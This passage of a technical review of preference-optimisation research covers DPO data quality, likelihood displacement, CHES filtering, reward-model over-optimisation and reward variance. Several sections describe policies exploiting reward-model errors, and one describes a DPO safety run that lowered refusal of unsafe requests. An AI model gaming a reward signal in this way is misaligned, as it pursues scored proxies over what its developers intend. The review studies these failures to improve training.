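*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly describes preference optimisation as mostly reweighting behaviour that the model can already produce. It presents the restriction to previously collected comparisons as the main weakness of offline training.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula returns exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. A smaller $\beta$ loosens the limit. In the table, only half of the chosen responses are warm, but 94% of the policy's are, so the policy can be better than the average chosen response.

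### Chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap

To test this, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO, starting from a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

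| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, whereas changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9 points. The rejected responses had a wider range of reward scores than the chosen ones, so the small effect isn't due to the rejected responses being too similar to each other. The win rate on UltraFeedback rose steadily as the rejected response got worse, although Pan and colleagues describe the effect of rejected quality as irregular.

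When the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between them. A further experiment on UltraFeedback therefore varied the chosen response's quality and the gap separately.

| Average score of chosen response | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
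| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical, while improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar. This suggests that some of the benefit of clear-cut pairs in other experiments came from higher-quality chosen responses. However, the smallest average gap here was still 1.34, so the results don't show what happens when two responses are almost equally good.

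Pan and colleagues also kept the best responses as the chosen ones and generated the rejected ones from the current policy. They prove that, for small $\beta$, DPO on such pairs is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This is because a policy's log-probability gradient, averaged over its own samples, is zero, so the rejected responses' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel out if their weights are similar. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, so the comparison labels added little beyond identifying which text to imitate.

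### When the data come from a different model

If another model wrote both responses in every pair, the data may not cover the policy's own faults, even when the chosen responses are good. DPO may instead train the policy to avoid faults it doesn't have.

Xu and colleagues found that DPO did poorly on safety preferences from the SafeRLHF dataset when its starting model had been tuned on different data. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses first reduced the mismatch and improved the result. Iterative DPO also helped. In this method, the latest policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs before the cycle repeats. PPO still outperformed DPO across their tests, which ranged from dialogue to programming competitions.

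Replacing part of the dataset once, before training, takes less compute. Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model for 10% or 20% of UltraFeedback prompts and put the highest-scoring one into the pair. With high-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 80.8% to 82.2% and 81.9%, respectively, but truthfulness scores fell by about two points.

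With poorer chosen responses, the reported gain was under two points, from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. Even that may be too high, because the baseline figures match those of the low tier in the earlier experiment, while the listed quality score is the medium tier's. Against the medium tier's 26.7, the gain is at most one point. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the chosen responses changed. In its algorithm, a new response becomes the chosen one if it scores higher than the original, but in its description of the datasets, the chosen responses stay the same. If some of them did improve, the gain in the high-quality case wouldn't come from coverage alone.

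Kim and colleagues explain why repeating the process could help further. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, so its next samples cover the target better and their labels are more informative. Methods that keep sampling from the initial policy lack this advantage, which also affects how fast training converges. Their proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that a simple linear-softmax policy can represent the target. They note that, in practice, repeated training on the same AI labeller's judgements can lead to overfitting.

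Sampling from the policy can also miss good responses that it rarely produces. If the policy produces an excellent plan one time in 10,000, eight samples per prompt will include such a plan for only about one prompt in 1,250. A person or a stronger model could write such a plan and add it as a chosen response.

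## Which data make training unstable?

In DPO, the clearest cause of instability is pairs of responses that the model represents similarly, even when every label is correct. Training on these pairs can make both responses less likely and an answer with the opposite meaning more likely. In RLHF, instability comes from errors in the reward model's scores, which the policy learns to exploit. Wrong labels add to these errors, but too little data or too narrow a range of responses can also cause them. A poor choice of $\beta$ or learning rate can produce the same symptoms even with good data, and only some experiments rule this out.

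### How both probabilities can fall

Suppose DPO trains a model to answer a question with "No" rather than "Never". Each possible answer has a score for how strongly it agrees: −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" differs from "Never" only in disagreeing less, so the update pushes the model towards agreement. In a simple softmax model, a push of size 1 multiplies each answer's probability by $e$ raised to that answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

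| Answer | Agreement | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 90% | 24.7% | −1.29 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 5% | 0.5% | −2.29 |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 74.8% | +2.71 |

Both answers in the pair have lost probability, but "Never" has lost more. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has grown from 0 to 0.1, so the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644, even though the model now usually says "Yes".

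These numbers are invented, but in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern, called likelihood displacement, in real models. In their simplest test, a model responded to a statement with one token indicating whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

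| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
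| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's fall from 99% to 3% was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The harmful shifts happened when the two answers had similar meanings, and they could be temporary. In one test without the fine-tuning stage, the researchers trained Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never". After 5 steps, "Yes" was among the three fastest-growing tokens in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 40 percentage points. By step 25, "No" had gained 94 points in all ten.

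### Similar representations and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to responses that have similar hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the vector a language model computes from the text so far and uses to calculate the probabilities of the next token. If two responses have similar hidden embeddings, an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

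Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures this for a whole pair. Add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of the chosen response to get $H_c$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_r$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. With $H_c = (2, 1)$, a rejected response with $H_r = (1, -2)$ scores −5 and one with $H_r = (2, 2)$ scores 1. One with $H_r = (4, 2)$, which points in the same direction as $H_c$ but is twice as long, scores 5. Pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high because hidden embeddings mostly point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from the two responses were positive.

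The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients between −2 and 2 with the value 1. To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two responses can be worded quite differently and still cause it.

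Near-copies are common in real data. One UltraFeedback pair has "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" as the chosen response and "Dan got coke out of the cooler" as the rejected one. Another has "Female." as both responses. The second pair is harmless in DPO because identical texts have a margin of zero and their gradients cancel. Pairs that differ slightly, like the first, are more dangerous because DPO can widen the margin only by exaggerating the small difference.

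### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt they took from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and they preferred refusals to answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

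DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate instead of raising it. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. The models already refused most requests, so both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and compliant answers became more likely.

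This result came from unclear preferences in the data, not from wrong or inconsistent labels. When both responses were of the same type, choosing the winner at random led to similar results, so it hardly mattered which refusal won.

When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores were kept, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. The researchers also tried adding a fine-tuning term to the loss to directly raise the chosen response's probability, and training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled responses from a range of models. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs, with the standard deviation.

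| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, lowest-CHES pairs | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 | Rose |
| DPO with fine-tuning term, all pairs | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 | Rose less than with filtering |
| DPO, human-labelled responses | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 | Did not fall |

The chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability when the pairs were filtered, but filtering seems to have changed where that probability went. The fine-tuning term stopped this displacement but improved refusals less than filtering did. For Llama, the spread between runs, which is also a form of instability, was about eight times as large with all the pairs as with the filtered ones. However, three runs are too few to measure a spread well, and the difference for Gemma was much smaller.

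### Why the rejected response falls so fast

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three successive problems in DPO. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into only suppressing rejected responses, and the lost probability disperses to responses not in the data.

They derive this from the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_c$ for the chosen response and $\pi_r$ for the rejected one:

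$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_r}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response has a probability $\pi_r$ of 0.004, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in $\pi_r$ as to the same change in the chosen response's probability. As $\pi_r$ approaches zero, the gradient with respect to $\pi_r$ grows without limit, while the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. Yan and colleagues contrast this with reward-model training, where the gradients for the two scores are equal and opposite.

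The contrast depends on which variable the gradients are taken with respect to. DPO's two gradients are also equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities, which correspond to the reward model's scores. In the paper's appendix, the gradients for individual tokens are also of similar size for both responses.

A log-probability can fall indefinitely but can't rise above zero. If the chosen response starts with a probability of 20%, its log-probability can rise by at most 1.6. A margin of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires a gap of 5 between the two responses' log-ratios, so the rejected response's log-probability must fall by at least 3.4, which reduces its probability to about 3% of the original value or less. This can also lower the probability of text that the two responses share.

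Yan and colleagues trained a small network on 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. At first, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the chosen responses lost probability too, and the unseen ones gained it. The effect was mildest when every response in the data started at a probability of 12%, which imitates on-policy data. It was worse when the chosen or rejected responses started at 2%, as if another model had written them. The simulation exaggerates the problem, because the network trained on the same few pairs up to 2,000 times, whereas DPO often makes only one pass over its data.

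### Does a falling probability predict worse results?

Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the language models Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems. The chosen solutions came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset, and the rejected ones from either Baichuan2-33B or an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the answers on two test sets. The table shows the average percentage of answers that received full marks, and how much the log-probability per token changed for the 13B model.

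| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B score | 33B score | Change in chosen, 13B | Change in rejected, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 | +0.05 | −0.31 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 | +0.09 | −0.12 |

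On-policy pairs gave the best results for both models. Yan and colleagues credit the slow fall in the probability of rejected responses, but among the three other 13B models, the one whose rejected responses lost probability fastest scored highest. Displacement, in which chosen responses lose probability, doesn't explain the scores either, since it occurred only in the most successful run.

For the 13B model, the "on-policy" pairs weren't strictly on-policy, because the 33B model had written them. The 13B model gave the chosen responses an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model, although Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write alike. Some of the 13B model's gain may come from learning from a stronger model. On-policy data can also be harmful. In the refusal experiment, the pairs came from the model in training and did serious damage,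 because the two responses were so often of the same kind. The pairs in the mathematics experiment were probably clearer, because GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight candidates and the researchers discarded prompts where all were good or all were bad.

There is a further reason why a falling chosen probability may be normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. Those responses then look roughly like samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is approximately

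$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(y_c)\big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not the policy improves. In experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses lost probability, and declined only after that probability had fallen further.

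### DPO-Shift and its cost

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, counter displacement by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_c) - f\,\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

In ordinary DPO, lowering the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses by 1 each leaves the loss unchanged. If the rejected log-ratio is multiplied by $f = 0.9$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the same change lowers the margin by 0.01 and raises the loss, which discourages both from falling together.

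A smaller $f$ protects the chosen responses more, but the model separates the two responses less well and ranks fewer pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, the gain in the chosen response's log-probability over ordinary DPO is proportional to $1 - f$ and to how closely the two responses' gradients align. On UltraFeedback, they found that the gradients aligned positively for 71.4% of pairs. The change in the margin between the two responses is also proportional to $1 - f$, but it was negative for 81.7% of pairs.

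The benefit to the models' answers was modest. Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 on MT-Bench after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$, 6.44 with $f = 0.95$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. For Qwen2-7B, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, but raising it gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. Perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5 with $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO. This result is not fully independent evidence of a benefit, because perplexity is calculated from the same probability that the method was designed to protect.

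### How a policy finds a reward model's errors

In RLHF, the policy generates the responses it is trained on, so an error that rarely affects the reward model's test results can come to affect most of the policy's responses. Suppose a few mislabelled pairs contain the phrase "You've got this!", and the reward model learns to overrate it. The phrase is rare in the test data, so the reward model's accuracy hardly changes. But responses containing the phrase get higher scores, so reinforcement learning makes it more frequent until it appears in nearly every reply.

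*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI, a different team from those behind the T5 and Selective DPO experiments, separates two ways in which this goes wrong. The milder one is random error. If a response's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

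with both quantities measured from their averages. If the error has half the variance of the quality, a response that scores 3 above average is on average only 2 better. If the variances are equal, it is 1.5 better. Random error of this kind wastes part of the improvement, but higher scores still mean better responses.

True quality falls only if the errors are larger among the responses that the policy moves towards. Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, even beyond the point where it helps. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to responses unlike those in the training data. By this account, scattered label errors mainly reduce the gains from RLHF, whereas gaps in coverage can turn them into losses. Label errors that share a pattern can also cause losses.

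### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of human labellers. It labelled up to 90,000 training comparisons, always in favour of the response it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those models, with either PPO or best-of-n sampling.

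Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The first term is the initial improvement and the second is the damage from over-optimisation. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. At $d = 5$, the whole gain would be gone.

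The labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard, so over-optimisation can occur without wrong labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, although $a$ and $b$ followed no simple formula as the data grew. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while one pass over four times as much data helped substantially, so the benefit came from the new comparisons rather than the extra training steps.

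Collecting new labels during training should reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, provided the constants stay the same. This leaves $a$ unchanged, so it doesn't recover the gain lost to random error.

### More data and noisier labels

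Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the formula for data size that the 2022 study lacked. They imagine responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The expected best of $m$ draws is about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons says something about at most $2M$ responses, so it can't support a larger gain than the best of those. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain at $s\sqrt{2K}$. Together, and apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as

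$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing more divergence adds a risk of over-optimisation without raising the limit. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues labelled pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of those pairs. They then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But $\log M$ explained almost as much (99.0%).

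They also drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and kept the starting model, the pairs and their order the same. The peak still rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the fit was slightly looser, at about 95–96%. This result concerns only the shape of the curve, because in their theory noise can still lower the guaranteed gain at every data size. They also suggest that noisy labels need more data before the trend becomes clear. They trained no policy, so they did not test whether noisy labels make PPO erratic.

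Evidence on label noise during PPO comes mainly from Coste and colleagues. Their single reward models, trained with 25% of labels wrong, were prone to over-optimisation. Combining several reward models still helped when they raised the noise to 35%. With 25% noise and a small KL penalty, policies trained on the combined scores stayed close to their best quality after 10,000 PPO steps. The combined models had all learned from the same wrong labels, so the benefit probably came from cancelling errors that differed between them.

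### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO's results can rise and fall in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on Reddit TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a different loss) at seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

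At low values of $\beta$, the 6.9B models often performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. The decline was not visible in the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward, so a developer has to judge new responses during training to notice it.

The main experiments all used the same data, so they can't show how label noise affects the curves. A small example in the paper, similar to the counterexamples on coverage, does connect the curves to inconsistent labels. Suppose one labeller prefers the warm reply, another prefers the blunt one, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Any policy that also gives the two replies equal probability then minimises the DPO loss, including, in the limit, one that never writes either.

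### Is the cause the data or the settings?

The curves of Rafailov and colleagues show that changing $\beta$ alone can cause a decline on the same data, and changing the loss can too. When Yang and colleagues raised the factor $f$ in their loss from 1 to 1.05, Llama-3-8B trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs soon produced unreadable text. A collapse is therefore evidence of bad data only if the data were varied while the settings were kept fixed.

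Razin and colleagues come close to this for DPO, since their CHES comparison trained models on different preference pairs. In the single-token experiments, they discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, to exclude cases where the optimiser had become unstable. Their theory describes training with extremely small steps, so displacement can occur without a high learning rate.

The Baichuan2 experiment used one set of hyperparameters for all four data sources, with $\beta = 0.1$. Yan and colleagues call these the best settings they found, but they don't report tuning them for each source. A learning rate that suits on-policy pairs may be too high for unfamiliar ones. The paper also gives the learning rate as both $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. In a separate comparison, a reward model's accuracy rose steadily while DPO's fluctuated on the same data, so the data can't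 explain the difference, though the training settings might.

For reward models, Gao and colleagues separated the amount of data from the number of training steps. Aouad and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed but made one update per 600 comparisons, so the number of updates rose with the size of the dataset, from 1 for the smallest to 500 for the largest. Some of the growth they attribute to data may come from longer training.

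*Secrets of RLHF* provides the best evidence that labels themselves can destabilise PPO. In its experiment, correcting suspect labels steadied training, though the usual KL penalty was omitted. For DPO, the T5 experiments varied both the noise rate and $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ didn't offset the noise, so the loss of quality wasn't due only to a weak penalty.

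## Which data make training slow?

RLHF learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually generates, even if it ranks them perfectly. DPO learns slowly when good responses are rare in the data, or when the pairs came from an earlier or different model. Labelling fresh responses from the current policy helps both methods, but it requires several smaller rounds of data collection, or even hundreds, instead of one large one. Nearly all the measurements use a reward model in place of human labellers.

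### Three measures of speed

The number of gradient steps determines how much computing a training run needs, and the number of labelled pairs determines how much annotation costs. Training also pauses during each round of data collection while the model writes new responses and labellers judge them.

A method that needs fewer labels can need more rounds of labelling. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated labels. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. It collected labels 64 at a time and updated the reward model and the policy after each batch, so 20,000 labels would take about 313 rounds. Offline RLHF needs only one round because it collects all its pairs from the starting model.

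### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The reward variance is how much a reward model's scores differ among the responses that the current policy produces for a prompt. It equals

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy answers the panicking speaker with the warm reply, the numbered plan or the blunt reply, each about a third of the time, and almost never with an insult. Two reward models rank the four replies in the same order, and their scores span the same range.

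| Reply | Policy's probability | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Plan | 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Blunt | 33.3% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Insult | Almost 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.167 | 0.0017 |

Most of the range of model B's scores separates the insult from the other replies, which doesn't help train a policy that never writes insults. In a simple softmax policy, the gradient for each reply's logit is the reply's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. A step of size 1 raises the warm reply's probability from 33.3% to 39.0% with model A, but only to 33.9% with model B. Some algorithms divide each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which would make the two models equivalent here. This division would also magnify any random errors in model B's scores.

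Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. (Razin was also first author of the study on likelihood displacement.) If $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the starting policy, then the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3}$$

A variance 100 times lower therefore makes this minimum about 4.6 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, and to any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, as language models do. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so training can't soon escape the flat region. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning over images and text, proves a complementary theorem that the expected improvement from a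 basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

Razin and colleagues prove two further results for tabular policies, in which every response has its own independent logit. First, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly makes it fast. The fast training takes time inversely proportional to the starting probability of one particular good response. That probability is tiny for a long text, so the result is a theoretical possibility rather than a guide to what developers should expect. Second, which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

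### Reward variance in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs were written by the starting policy from 0% to 100%. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model ranked responses as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

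| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
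| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with a learned reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, as is usual in over-optimisation.

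After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the squeezed one strongly influences them, as the researchers acknowledge. Among the five trained normally, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two made training faster. The evidence that variance matters independently of accuracy comes from the two models with perfect rankings.

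Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains didn't carry over to the gold reward. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so it helps only if the scores are reasonably accurate.

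Later work on benchmarks also suggests that a reward model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will improve a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advises developers using PPO to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was much more informative.

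### What this implies for collecting labels

In the five reward models' training data, replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the policy doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback responses by 13 percentage points. Replacing three quarters of them gave nearly the same variance as replacing them all, and lowered accuracy by only three points. A mixture therefore seems sensible, at least when the labels come from a consistent gold model.

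The following points are inferences, because none of these experiments used human labels or varied the noise rate. A developer who switches to a different starting policy should probably spend some of the labelling budget on pairs from the new policy. Noisy labels should also slow RLHF down, because they shrink the score gaps. If every gap fell to a quarter of its size, the variance would fall to a sixteenth and the theorem's minimum time would grow about 2.5 times, unless the developer rescaled the scores. Noisy labels also require more pairs. Low variance is sometimes appropriate, however. If people are evenly split between the policy's usual responses, a calibrated reward model should score them almost equally, and the policy has little to learn.

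### How the sampling distribution shapes DPO

DPO has no reward model to spread scores apart, so its speed depends directly on which responses appear in the pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied coverage, analyse a single gradient step. They compare how often a response truly beats its opponents in the data, $P_w$, with how often the policy's implicit rewards predict that it will, $P_{w,\theta}$. The change in its implicit reward is proportional to

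$$p(x,y)\,\big(P_w - P_{w,\theta}\big)$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear in the data. At the start of DPO, every predicted win rate is 50%. If the warm reply really wins 80% of its comparisons, the gap is 30 points. Once the policy predicts 75%, the gap is 5 points and the push is a sixth as strong. A reply that appears in one pair in 100 gets a tenth of the push of an equally underrated reply that appears in one pair in 10.

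This theorem, like Pan and colleagues' theorem on uncovered responses, assumes that each response can be adjusted separately, but the researchers' own experiment shows where that assumption fails. When they took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it and unrelated responses hardly changed. But a response with a similar meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to updates for one response also changing the probabilities of related responses. This effect could speed up learning when related pairs agree, since training on one pair then helps the model learn the others, and slow it down when their updates conflict.

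To study speed without spill-over, they use a toy model in which a prompt is a vector and a response is a single number. The reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy draws responses from a normal distribution around its current guess. They compare ordinary pairs, in which both responses are random draws, with best-of-$K$ pairs, in which one response is the best of $K$ draws. The two quantities that matter are an upper bound on the gradient's size and the curvature of the loss, which is greater when the data determine the answer more precisely.

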